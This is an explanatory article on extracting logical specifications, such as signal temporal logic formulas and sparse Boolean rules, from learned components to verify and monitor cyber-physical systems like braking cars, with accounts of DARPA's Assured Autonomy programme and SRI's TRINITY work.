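# Extracting logic from learned models to verify cyber-physical systems

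## Why learned components need extracted specifications

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump, software senses and acts on a physical process. Engineers used to write all of that software by hand, and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and circuits, developed around hand-written designs. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, most often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and has no written description. The research described here tries to recover that description from the trained component, in a logical form that a proof about the whole system can use and that a program can check while the system runs.

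### A braking car and its proof

Take a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and must never come closer to it than 5 metres. The conventional way to guarantee this, as *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) outlines it, is to model the car's motion mathematically, write a control program, write down the safety requirement and prove that the program preserves it. Suppose the car accelerates at no more than A, brakes at b, and receives a new command every T seconds. With d for the gap and v for the speed, the whole control program can be one rule: accelerate only if

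d ≥ 5 + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

and otherwise brake fully. The right-hand side adds up the 5 metres, the distance covered during one more step of acceleration, and the distance then needed to stop. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, it comes to about 47.8 metres.

The proof relies on the stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) metres for a car at speed v. If the gap is at least 5 metres longer than the stopping distance at the start, it always will be, because full braking shortens both at the same rate and the rule permits acceleration only when the condition will still hold after the step.

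*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says that any such proof requires three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. A verification tool takes these and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. For the car, the system model contains the rule and the equations of motion. The environment model contains the assumptions that the obstacle stands still and that the road surface lets the brakes deliver b. The property is the 5-metre requirement. The proof concerns the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical process acting on each other over time. Braking changes the speed, the speed changes the gap, and the gap determines the next command.

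When a neural network replaces the rule, we lose the fact about the controller on which the proof depended. In one experiment in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a network predicts the braking force u directly from an image, and the car decelerates at 0.009u + 0.0042. The physics still fits on one line, but there is no longer a rule that describes how the controller chooses u.

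### What training leaves out

The network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. All the numbers are stored in a file, but no line of that file relates the gap to the braking force. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) describes networks as large, nonlinear and often incomprehensible to people. It also notes that checking even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with network size. Engineers therefore mostly treat networks as black boxes. In the image-based braking experiment, joining more than three control steps into a single analysis was impractical. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Deshmukh and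 Sankaranarayanan) reports more early success with control networks than with perception networks, because control networks are much smaller.

Learned components lack a specification, a precise logical statement of what a component or system does or must do. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes this to training, which derives the model directly from data samples. For example, no programmer has to define a pedestrian to train a pedestrian detector, and nobody knows how to define one in terms of pixels. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says such models cannot be completely specified and recommends partial specifications, which give conditions that any correct model must meet. It also lists inferring concise specifications from a model's behaviour as a promising direction.

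Seshia and colleagues find problems with all three inputs to the proof. A device driver has a narrow interface, so someone verifying it can let the environment do anything that a few constraints allow. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to cover everything produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Human drivers vary, and a model of them learned from data is only as good as the data. On the system side, verifiers normally start from a C program or a circuit and remove detail until the problem is manageable. A deep network is hard to simplify this way even after training has stopped, and if the system goes on learning in use, an old proof applies only to an earlier version of it. The remaining two difficulties are with tools and design. Most verification engines return yes or no, but engineers also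 need quantities and realistic test data, and there was no theory of how to combine learned and conventional parts so that the whole is correct by construction. The work appeared again in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, as *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

One answer to the specification problem is to state the requirement for the whole vehicle rather than for the network. A requirement to keep a minimum distance, for example, is easy to write down and doesn't refer to any learned component. Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, describes this as a choice between verifying the object detector and verifying the system that contains it.

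This settles what to prove, but a proof about the vehicle still needs some fact about what the network computes, just as the hand proof needed the rule. To provide such facts, Seshia and colleagues call for abstractions of learned components that verification tools can handle. They suggest that a "likely specification" inferred from behaviour could suffice at the component's interface, and extraction starts from this idea.

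### Contracts, surrogates and fidelity

The extracted fact can be a contract, which states that if the inputs meet an assumption, the outputs meet a guarantee. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give a numerical example in which a controller's output must lie within [−1, 1] whenever its input lies within [−2, 2]. *SpecRepair* (2021) uses the same form for networks, pairing a set of inputs with a set of permitted outputs. A useful contract for the braking network would require at least a certain braking force for every image taken within a certain distance of an obstacle.

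Extraction can also produce a surrogate, which is a rule, tree, automaton or polynomial that replaces the learned component in a proof. Its fidelity is how often, or how closely, its output matches the component's. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) built simple surrogates for two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, as part of their work on an emergency-braking car in which the network only detects the obstacle and a conventional controller applies the brakes. They took pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its lateral position, its distance and the brightness, recorded each network's output at 1,000 combinations, and interpolated linearly between those outputs. On 300 randomly picked cases, the surrogate disagreed with AlexNet on 26 (8.67%) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (17.33%).

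Inception-v3 was the better classifier on these roads, but its surrogate was less faithful. Fidelity measures how often a surrogate agrees with the network, including when the network is wrong. A surrogate that corrected the network's errors could not be used to find out whether those errors cause a crash. A rate measured on 300 images also doesn't bound the disagreement on other images. To extend a proof about the surrogate to the network, researchers need a guaranteed bound on the difference between them, which they have obtained for some neural controllers.

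### Signal temporal logic

Requirements on a car concern quantities that change over time. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for statements about real-valued signals over bounded time. Its smallest formulas are predicates μ, inequalities such as "gap ≥ 5". Larger ones follow the grammar

φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

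where ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", and U is "until". The other operators are abbreviations: "or" (∨) comes from "not" and "and", "eventually" F[a,b] φ stands for true U[a,b] φ, and "globally" G[a,b] φ stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. Formulas nest. A stabilisation property that Maler and Ničković state in words, that after a trigger a signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300, becomes trigger ⇒ F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1).

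An STL formula is either true or false of a given signal. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) adds a numerical value called robustness, written ρ, which is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. The magnitude of ρ measures by how much.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
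| f(x) ≥ c | the inequality is true at t | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest ρ(φ, t′) in that window |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) in that window |

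The formula "φ₁ until φ₂" requires φ₂ to become true at some time in the window, with φ₁ true up to then. Each time in the window has a score, which is the smaller of φ₂'s robustness at that time and φ₁'s lowest robustness before it. The formula's robustness is the largest of these scores.

Here is a car that starts 30 metres from an obstacle at 12 m/s and brakes at a steady 3 m/s²:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
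|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 19.5 | 12 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Speed (m/s) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The predicate "gap ≥ 5" has robustness 25, 14.5, 7, 2.5 and 1 at the five times. G[0,4] (gap ≥ 5) takes the smallest of these, 1, so the car meets the requirement by 1 metre. Both signals only fall, so nothing worse happens between the samples. A second requirement is that the car slow to 2 m/s or less within 3 seconds. The predicate "speed ≤ 2" has robustness 2 minus the speed, which gives −10, −7, −4 and −1 over the first 3 seconds. F[0,3] takes the largest, −1, so the car fails this requirement. The two requirements have robustness −1 when joined by "and" and 1 when joined by "or". If the car has 4 seconds to slow down instead of 3, the robustness of the speed requirement rises to 2, so that of the conjunction rises to 1.

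That last step compares metres with metres per second. The sign of the result is reliable whatever the units, but its size means little unless the signals are rescaled. Authors also differ on whether a robustness of exactly zero counts as satisfaction.

### What each kind of check can conclude

Testing runs the car, or a simulation of it, on chosen inputs and checks each run. It can prove that a fault exists, but it can't rule out faults in other runs. Testing every possible input is infeasible when the car uses a camera, because Dreossi and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images at 1000 × 600 pixels.

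Falsification uses simulation to search for a behaviour that violates a specification. The tool varies the inputs to lower the robustness and has a counterexample as soon as it falls below zero. A search that finds nothing is inconclusive. Dreossi and colleagues narrowed the search by analysing the car first with an imaginary detector that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. A detection error can affect safety only where the car is safe with the first detector and unsafe with the second, so they looked for misclassified images there. A network can misclassify many images without affecting safety, for instance when the obstacle is still far away. Dreossi and colleagues also say that one cannot expect to prove correctness for systems of this kind, which may include black-box parts.

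Formal verification seeks a proof that covers every permitted starting state and every permitted input. A common method is reachability analysis, which computes a sound enclosure, a set proved to contain every state the system can enter from given starting states. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because an enclosure usually includes states that the system never reaches. Exact answers are not available in general, since the reachability problem is undecidable even for some simple-looking systems. The proof also applies to the real system only where the model's assumptions hold. For example, a proof that assumes a car brakes at b does not cover driving on ice, where the car may not be able to brake that hard.

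A runtime monitor is a program that checks a specification against the running system and raises an alarm if the system violates it. It works on the real car and needs no model of the surrounding traffic, but its conclusions cover only the execution it has observed. It can also check the assumptions on which a proof rests, so Seshia and colleagues want designers to choose assumptions that the system can check efficiently as it runs.

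### Descriptions and requirements

The word "specification" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan warn that many companies use "requirements" for statements of desired behaviour and "specification" for a high-level description of the embedded code. The same ambiguity is more dangerous in research on extraction, because a formula that describes what a component does looks exactly like one that prescribes what it should do.

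In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues learn STL formulas from recorded signals alone. In their introductory example, the formula that closely fits the recording is that the vehicle's speed falls to 8 or below within 6 seconds of starting a turn. This formula describes what the vehicle did, but judging whether 8 is slow enough for the bend requires information about tyres, roads and passengers that the recording doesn't contain.

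Suppose extraction from the braking network returned G (gap ≥ 3.2), meaning that the gap is always at least 3.2 metres. If this formula were adopted as the requirement, the car would pass, because any component satisfies a requirement taken from its own behaviour. Comparing the formula with the independent requirement of 5 metres reveals a fault. The proof should therefore use the extracted description as a premise and the requirement as its conclusion, and the requirement has to come from a person, a regulation or a standard.

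A formula learned from recordings of careful human drivers is a partial exception, because it may come close to what people want. The 2018 survey suggests training data as a source of specifications. But the data also contain the drivers' bad habits, and somebody still has to read the formula and decide whether to adopt it. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, also describes writing requirements from scratch as challenging even for ordinary signals, partly because a signal's behaviour has so many features that one might specify.

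### Extract, check, prove, monitor

Much of the work in this field, including SRI International's TRINITY work, contributes to one or more steps in a sequence of four. First, researchers extract a rule, formula, tree, automaton or contract from the network or its recorded behaviour. Second, they check its fidelity by sampling or, better, by proving a bound on the error. Third, they prove that the extracted object, together with the models of the car and its surroundings, implies the requirement. Fourth, they build a monitor for the proof's assumptions, such as the range of distances and light levels in which the extracted object is faithful, or the braking that the road surface allows.

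An alarm from the monitor means that the proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, so the car needs a safe fallback. Seshia and colleagues point to the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, verified backup. The braking car could fall back on the hand-written rule from the start of the example, provided that a sensor other than the camera measures the gap.

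## The research programme, its papers and its tutorials

Researchers developed most of these techniques separately. A US defence programme that began in 2017 and a 2019 tutorial then presented them as parts of one effort.

### Continual assurance

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched the Assured Autonomy programme with a meeting for prospective teams. Engineers then determined whether an autonomous system was safe only once, when they deployed it, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017).

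DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines the programme's goal as "continual assurance". Engineers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change. For the braking car, the proof would hold provisionally for one version of the network and one set of road conditions. If the manufacturer retrained the network or sold the car in a snowier country, engineers would have to recheck the proof's assumptions and perhaps redo the proof. DARPA also defined learned components broadly, covering classifiers, control policies trained by reward, and algorithms that learn how a physical system moves, so that tools built for one might work for another.

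DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported three demonstrations 18 months into the programme. The one by HRL Laboratories came closest to the sequence of extraction, proof and monitoring. Its researchers made mathematical models of the learned components, attached computer-checked safety proofs, and ran a monitor that measured how far the real system deviated from the model. They tried this on a Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles.

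The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small aircraft taxiing along an airfield. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that uses formal models and specifications to design and analyse systems with learned parts. When something degraded or blocked the camera image, a safety routine stopped the aircraft until it could continue. The aircraft steered around obstacles. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area.

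DARPA's account gives no failure rates or numbers of runs, so it is evidence that the tools can operate on real vehicles and not much more. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the tools.

SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, received $2.02 million under the programme. According to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, the result was TrinityAI, short for trustworthy, resilient and interpretable AI.

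### SRI's papers

Susmit Jha, who led this work, had earlier worked on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In 2010 he, Sanjit Seshia and two colleagues published a method that finds a short program by querying an oracle, which is anything that can give the right output for a chosen input. If two candidate programs fit the answers so far, the method looks for an input on which they give different outputs and queries the oracle on it. Jha later used an AI system as the oracle.

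The main papers in Jha's publication list, from the oldest to the newest, each took up a narrow question:

- *On Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae For Explaining AI Decisions* (2017): how can one find a Boolean formula that explains a black box's decision, if only a few of its many inputs matter?
- *TeLEx* (2017): which STL formula fits a set of recordings closely, when all the recordings show acceptable behaviour?
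- *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018): if a network's inputs stay within given ranges, what outputs can it produce?
- *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018): what do those output ranges imply once the network controls a physical process?
- *Sherlock* (2019): can engineers use range analysis as a ready-made tool for putting contracts on networks?
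- *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI* (2019): can one obtain a logical rule from an AI system that only labels inputs as positive or negative?

The last of these, Jha's *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI*, largely restates the 2017 problem of learning formulas that depend on a small, unknown subset of the inputs. He presented it to a new audience, at a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems with learned parts.

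These methods need different levels of access to the component, which is why their results differ in strength. TeLEx needs only recordings, so its formula is sure to hold only for those recordings. The Boolean method requires running the component on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, and it returns a formula with a stated level of confidence. Sherlock uses the network's weights, so its result can cover every input in a range. A company that buys a sealed perception unit could use the first two methods but not Sherlock.

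### The TRINITY tutorial

*Trust, Resilience and Interpretability of AI Models* (2019), a tutorial at a workshop on numerical software verification, groups the work under the name TRINITY. Its three components are verifying neural networks, using geometry to defend them against adversarial attacks, and extracting symbolic rules from trained models.

The verification part starts from contracts. *TRINITY*, the accompanying slides (Jha, 2019), bounds a network's output for a range of inputs, then places the network in a closed loop. The analysis alternates between calculating the range of commands the network can issue and the range of states those commands can lead to.

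An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a network to misclassify it. The geometric defence assumes that natural images occupy a thin, curved region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and that an attack pushes an image out of this region. A simple score for an image x is

d(x) = (1/|X|) Σ k(x, x′)

where the sum runs over every image x′ in the dataset X. If k is an ordinary distance, d is the average distance from x to the known images, and a high value is a reason to distrust the network's answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds* (2018), on which this part draws, found that adversarial images lay farther from the manifold than normal ones, and that the gap grew with the confidence of the attack. The defence flags suspicious inputs without repairing the network.

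The slides illustrate symbolic rules with a route planner. A user asks why the planned path avoids a certain cell of a map, and the method looks for an explanatory formula over the presence or absence of obstacles. A 50 × 50 grid allows 2^(2^2500) Boolean functions, so the method first finds the few obstacles that matter. According to the slides, it scales to about 200 variables.

A diagram near the start of the slides connects all this. Demonstrations yield specifications, the specifications guide the design and training of a controller, verification covers the trained model and the closed loop, and explanations go to a human user. The examples do not follow the diagram from end to end:

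| Technique | What the slides apply it to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range analysis and reachability | Neural controllers coupled to models of physical processes | Bounds on commands and states, used to check stability |
| Learning STL formulas | 220 GB of recordings from a Lincoln MKZ driven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Patterns of speed and steering during turns |
| Learning Boolean formulas | A route planner on a grid | Reasons why a path avoids a cell |
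| Learning tasks from demonstrations | An agent in a grid of coloured squares | "Avoid fire, reach a charger, and dry off first if wet" |
| Geometric defence | Handwritten digits and small photographs | A score for suspicious images |

Only the work in the first row combines two of the techniques on one system. The closed-loop analysis doesn't use the formulas learned from the Lincoln, and nobody extracts a rule from the neural controllers. TRINITY in 2019 was therefore a plan for combining methods, with separate evidence for each. A full test would apply extraction, proof and monitoring to one system, such as the braking car.

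The tutorial's abstract and slides also give different purposes for extraction. The abstract describes reverse engineering the model, while the slides introduce explanation as local to one decision and explicitly not reverse engineering. A local explanation is enough for a driver who wants to know why the car chose one bridge over another, but a proof requires a description that holds for every input the component may receive.

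### From extraction to monitoring

By 2022, the main question in SRI's teaching had become whether to trust a network on an input unlike its training data. *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, Jha's lecture at SRI's summer school, gives the example of a lane detector that was trained only in light rain and fails in heavy rain.

Jha also argues in the lecture that a monitor with no learned parts will raise many false alarms, because its crude picture of the world forces it to be cautious. Adding learned parts, however, may make it fail for the same reasons as the network it watches. He proposes that the monitor predict what the sensors should report next and treat a large error as a warning. He, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar had developed this idea as model-centred assurance in 2020. The design still includes logic extraction in a layer above the neural ones, where a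 learner in the style of the 2010 synthesis method produces logical concepts for the monitor to reason about.

The experiments in the lecture mostly concern the neural layers. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, a standard image classifier labelled 88.65% of objects correctly, and 79.17% when half of each object was hidden. Trinity, which also considers the surrounding objects, reached 95.51% and 93.13%. Bicycles made up about 1% of the objects, so these overall figures barely reflect how well either system recognised them. With half of each bicycle hidden, the standard classifier recognised 2.36% and Trinity 31.36%. That is a large improvement, but a car that misses two-thirds of half-hidden bicycles still needs another safeguard.

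A later summer-school lecture, Jha's *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, which cites papers from 2025, proposes using a vision-language model as a specification for a much smaller image classifier. The model is CLIP, a large network trained on images and text together. One can then check whether the small network, like CLIP, associates cars with metal and not with tails. This comparison is a useful test for odd associations, but it can't replace a requirement, because CLIP is itself a learned model without a specification.

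In the lecture's monitoring example, a person writes the rule that a vehicle must be braking at the next time step if its speed exceeds 25 mph and another car is within 25 metres. The rule is in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of discrete states. The vision-language model only has to report which objects stand in which relation to each other. SRI's group tested eight such models with four prompting methods. The models had limited success without further training, and fine-tuning improved them significantly. Jha calls the lack of quantitative reasoning a key limitation of the group's method for spotting out-of-place objects. Applying the 25-metre threshold also requires quantitative reasoning, so a separate sensor may be a better source for the distance.

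The same lecture lists two publications from 2025 that continue this direction, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* and *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled CPS in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*.

### Other ways of teaching the subject

*Logic-Enabled Learning, Verification & Explanation of ML Models*, a tutorial by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues (2021), starts from solvers rather than vehicles. Its five parts cover tools for automated reasoning, models that people can read, robustness, rigorous explanations, and recent results, including links with fairness. Its approach is to translate the model itself into logic so that a solver can reason about every input at once, whereas Jha's Boolean method queries the model as a black box.

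To address the worry that this must be too slow, they use a route-planning problem for 100 agents on a grid of 1,039 points. Its final formula had 2,946,190 variables. A solver found a solution, and the whole search took under 17 seconds of computing time. In the early 1990s, solvers could handle a few hundred variables. A formula's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its size, so this result doesn't show that a formula for a large neural network would be as easy to solve.

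Their case against unproved explanations is stronger. LIME, SHAP and Anchor are popular tools that explain a prediction by sampling similar inputs. An explanation is incorrect if some other input fits it but gets a different prediction. On the "adult" dataset, 61.3% to 80.5% of the explanations were incorrect, depending on the tool. Anchor's error rate ranged from 3.0% on one dataset to 99.7% on another, so a low error rate on one dataset did not predict a low rate on others. However, the tutorial's basic setting is a single classification, while a braking car makes a long series of decisions that each affect the next image.

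Runtime monitoring has its own tutorials, in which an engineer usually writes the specification by hand. In the stream-based language RTLola, for example, equations turn a drone's sensor readings into new streams, such as its distance from another aircraft and whether that distance is shrinking. A trigger then warns the drone if the other aircraft is close and still approaching. Analysing the equations beforehand shows how much memory the monitor needs, which matters on small onboard computers. An extracted formula could replace the hand-written specification without changing how the monitor works.

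### Who works on what

The groups overlap. Seshia, at Berkeley, co-authored both TeLEx and the work on verified AI, and Sriram Sankaranarayanan helped develop Sherlock. Chakraborty, Akshay and Seshia's *Explaining Decision-Making in (Semi-)Autonomous Vehicles*, a joint project between Berkeley and IIT Bombay, addresses the logic behind the decisions of learned components in vehicles.

Researchers at TU Wien and the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna use STL for monitoring, learning properties from data and designing controllers. Researchers at Toyota and Berkeley mined STL requirements from models of closed-loop control systems before TeLEx appeared. A group at the University of Southern California now learns STL formulas from data and derives rewards for reinforcement learning from specifications, so the logic shapes the controller during training.

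André Platzer's group, first at Carnegie Mellon University and later at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, contributes the proofs. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, handles systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Its ModelPlex method derives runtime monitors from the models in those proofs. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Koutsoukos at Vanderbilt, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input with a calibration set, to detect when a learned component is operating in unfamiliar conditions.

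Researchers have also proposed directly competing methods for neural controllers. At an April 2019 conference (programme on EasyChair), one talk described replacing the network with polynomial rules for reachability analysis. The next presented Verisig, which avoids polynomial approximation by rewriting the network as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with discrete jumps.

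## Learning Boolean rules by querying a decision-maker

A Boolean rule combines yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not", and is among the simplest descriptions to extract from a component. In *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae*, Jha, Sahai and colleagues (2018) extend their 2017 method for finding such rules. The method requires only running the component on chosen inputs, so it applies to a conventional route planner as readily as to a neural network.

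### Inquiries and explanations

The user starts with a vocabulary of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a given run. The question uses predicates that describe the output, and the answer uses predicates that describe the situation. For a braking car, the question might use "the car brakes fully", and the answer might use "the gap is under 20 metres", "a pedestrian is ahead" or "it is raining". A user or developer can write the predicates, or a tool can take them from the conditions in the component's program.

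An inquiry φ_Q is a Boolean combination of output predicates, and an explanation φ_R is a Boolean combination of the other predicates. The explanation is sufficient if φ_R ⇒ φ_Q, meaning the output has the property whenever the explanation is true. It is necessary and sufficient if φ_R ⇔ φ_Q. Suppose the car brakes fully when the gap is under 20 metres or a pedestrian is ahead, and at no other time. Then "the gap is under 20 metres" is a sufficient explanation, and "the gap is under 20 metres or a pedestrian is ahead" is a necessary and sufficient one. A sufficient explanation is often enough to prove that the car stops in time, because the proof depends on when the car will certainly brake.

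The component acts as an oracle. The method runs it on an input and labels the input positive if the output satisfies φ_Q and negative otherwise. The task is to find the formula that determines the labels.

With n predicates there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and in general the number of examples a learner needs grows exponentially with n. Jha and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the formula is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of the n predicates affect its value, without assuming which ones.

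### Finding the predicates that matter

The binary-search algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample random inputs until two of them have different labels. If a set number of samples all have the same label, treat the formula as constant and stop.
2. List the predicates on which the two inputs differ. Build a third input that takes half of these values from one input and half from the other, and query the oracle on it.
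3. The new label matches that of one of the two earlier inputs. Replace that input with the new one, which leaves a pair with different labels and about half as many differences. Repeat until the pair differs on one predicate. That predicate matters, because changing it alone changes the label.
4. Fix this predicate to true and start again from step 1, then do the same with it fixed to false.

Jha and colleagues illustrate this with five predicates and the hidden rule x₁ ∨ x₂. In the braking car example, x₁ could be the short gap and x₂ the pedestrian, while the irrelevant x₃, x₄ and x₅ could be rain, darkness and an uphill road.

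| Query | x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ x₅ | Label | Remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | T F T F F | positive | |
| Random input | F F F T T | negative | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅ |
| Halfway input | T F T T T | positive | x₁, x₃ |
| Halfway input | T F F T T | positive | x₁ |

The search has found x₁. With x₁ fixed to false, a similar search finds x₂. With x₁ fixed to true, every sample is positive, so that branch ends.

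Once the method has the relevant predicates, it finds the formula that connects them by using Jha's 2010 synthesis method, with formulas in place of programs. This takes at most 2ᵏ queries. A user who wants only a sufficient explanation can follow one branch in step 4 instead of both, which saves most of the work.

### How many samples are enough

Step 1 can go wrong if the samples all have the same label by chance. Suppose the formula is not constant. The k relevant predicates have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and at least one of these gives a label different from that of the starting input. A uniformly random sample hits such a combination with probability at least 1/2ᵏ, so m independent samples all miss with probability at most

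(1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᵐ ≤ e^(−m/2ᵏ)

For this to be at most 1 − κ, where κ is the desired confidence, it is enough to take

m = 2ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ))

The printed proof has its inequalities the wrong way round, but this value of m is correct. It doesn't depend on n.

With n = 1,000 predicates, of which k = 3 matter, and κ = 0.99, each check needs 8 × ln 100, or about 37 samples. Isolating a predicate takes at most 10 queries, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 differences to one. In the worst case, the recursion involves 15 checks and 7 searches, or about 625 queries in total.

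The total chance of error stays below 1% because checks after the first add almost nothing to it. At the first check, if a combination occurs one time in eight, the probability that all 37 samples miss it is 0.875³⁷, or about 0.007. After the algorithm has fixed one relevant predicate, at most two remain, so the combination it needs occurs at least one time in four. The chance of missing it then drops to at most 0.75³⁷, or about 0.00002.

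Doubling the vocabulary to 2,000 predicates adds one query to each search, or seven in all. Increasing k adds far more. With k = 10, each check needs about 4,700 samples and there can be 2,047 checks, which comes to roughly 9.7 million queries. Jha and colleagues give the general bound as O(2²ᵏ ln(n/(1 − κ))). *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) states that any classical method of this kind needs on the order of 2ᵏ + log n queries (a "junta" is a function of few variables). The binary search is therefore close to the best possible in its dependence on n, but it may be possible to improve its dependence on k.

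### The random walk

The 2018 paper adds a second algorithm, which changes one predicate at a time. At each step it picks one of the n predicates at random and flips it with probability ½. If the label changes, the flipped predicate matters, and no halving is necessary. The algorithm gives up after

2ᵏ · 2k² · (1 + log k) · log(n/(1 − κ))

steps without a change of label. Jha and colleagues conclude that the walk needs fewer queries than the binary search by a factor of 2ᵏ divided by a polynomial in k. For small k the polynomial is the larger of the two. In the example with 1,000 predicates, the limit for a single walk is already about 3,500 steps.

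The proof also has a gap, because it counts steps as though the walk picked only among the k relevant predicates, when it picks among all n. In 3,500 steps, a walk over 1,000 predicates would flip one of the three relevant ones only about five times, which is too few for 99% confidence. The walk needs on the order of n steps to reach any particular predicate, so the claimed logarithmic growth in n doesn't follow for the walk as defined. The experiments can't show whether the growth is logarithmic, because none of them varied the size of the vocabulary.

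### Planners, robots and a misread digit

The main case study, which also appears in the TRINITY slides, is a route planner that runs A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path across a map, on a 50 × 50 grid. Jha and colleagues asked why the path avoided the areas around three cells, X, Y and Z. A* had evaluated Y and rejected it as too costly. It had never evaluated X, which was reachable at a higher cost, or Z, which obstacles cut off completely, so its internal records could not distinguish the two.

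The vocabulary had 177 predicates, one for each obstacle on the map. Each query removed some obstacles and ran A* again. The confidence was 0.9.

| Area | Obstacles in the sufficient explanation | Binary search | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around Z | (42, 32) and (37, 32) | 48 queries, 2 min 4 s | 65 queries, 2 min 56 s |
| Around X | (2, 17) and (2, 18) | 57 queries, 2 min 44 s | 38 queries, 2 min 18 s |
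| Around Y | (4, 17) and (4, 18) | 45 queries, 1 min 48 s | 37 queries, 1 min 15 s |

Querying took far fewer runs than the 1.9 × 10⁵³ needed to try every combination of obstacles. However, all three answers only name a pair of obstacles. The vocabulary had no predicate for cost or reachability, so a reader can't tell from the answers that Z is unreachable while X is reachable but at a high cost.

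In the second study, four robots each headed for an assigned area and could swap destinations when doors closed. Four doors over 24 time steps gave 96 predicates. The binary search explained why Robot 1 ended up in Area 2 (the bottom door was closed at step 3) in 7 runs and 0.76 seconds, and why Robot 3 did not reach Area 3 (the top door was closed at step 4) in 6 runs and 0.61 seconds. Halving 96 predicates takes up to 7 queries, so few, if any, of these runs could have been used for the sampling that justifies a confidence figure. The paper's description of the simulation also attributes the swaps to the opposite doors and doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may only be a labeling error.

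The third study used a handwritten 4 from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the nine most similar training images, misclassified it as a 9 because six of the nine were 9s. The oracle labelled a modified image positive if fewer than six of its neighbours were 9s, and the predicates represented whether 4 × 4 blocks of pixels were dark or clear. Raising the confidence κ from 0.80 to 0.99 increased the running time from 112 to 510 seconds for the binary search and from 46 to 485 seconds for the random walk, which nearly eliminated the walk's speed advantage.

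None of the three decision-makers was a neural network, and none was part of a closed loop with a physical process. *TrinityAI*, an SRI talk by Jha and Lincoln, proposes further uses, including loan decisions and network defence. The proposed use closest to cyber-physical systems concerns an AI design tool that chooses buoyancy over propellers for a vehicle. The talk's explanation is that the mission requires a maximum speed below 0.1 m/s and an endurance of more than 16 hours. The talk reports no measurements for this case.

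### What the confidence figure assumes

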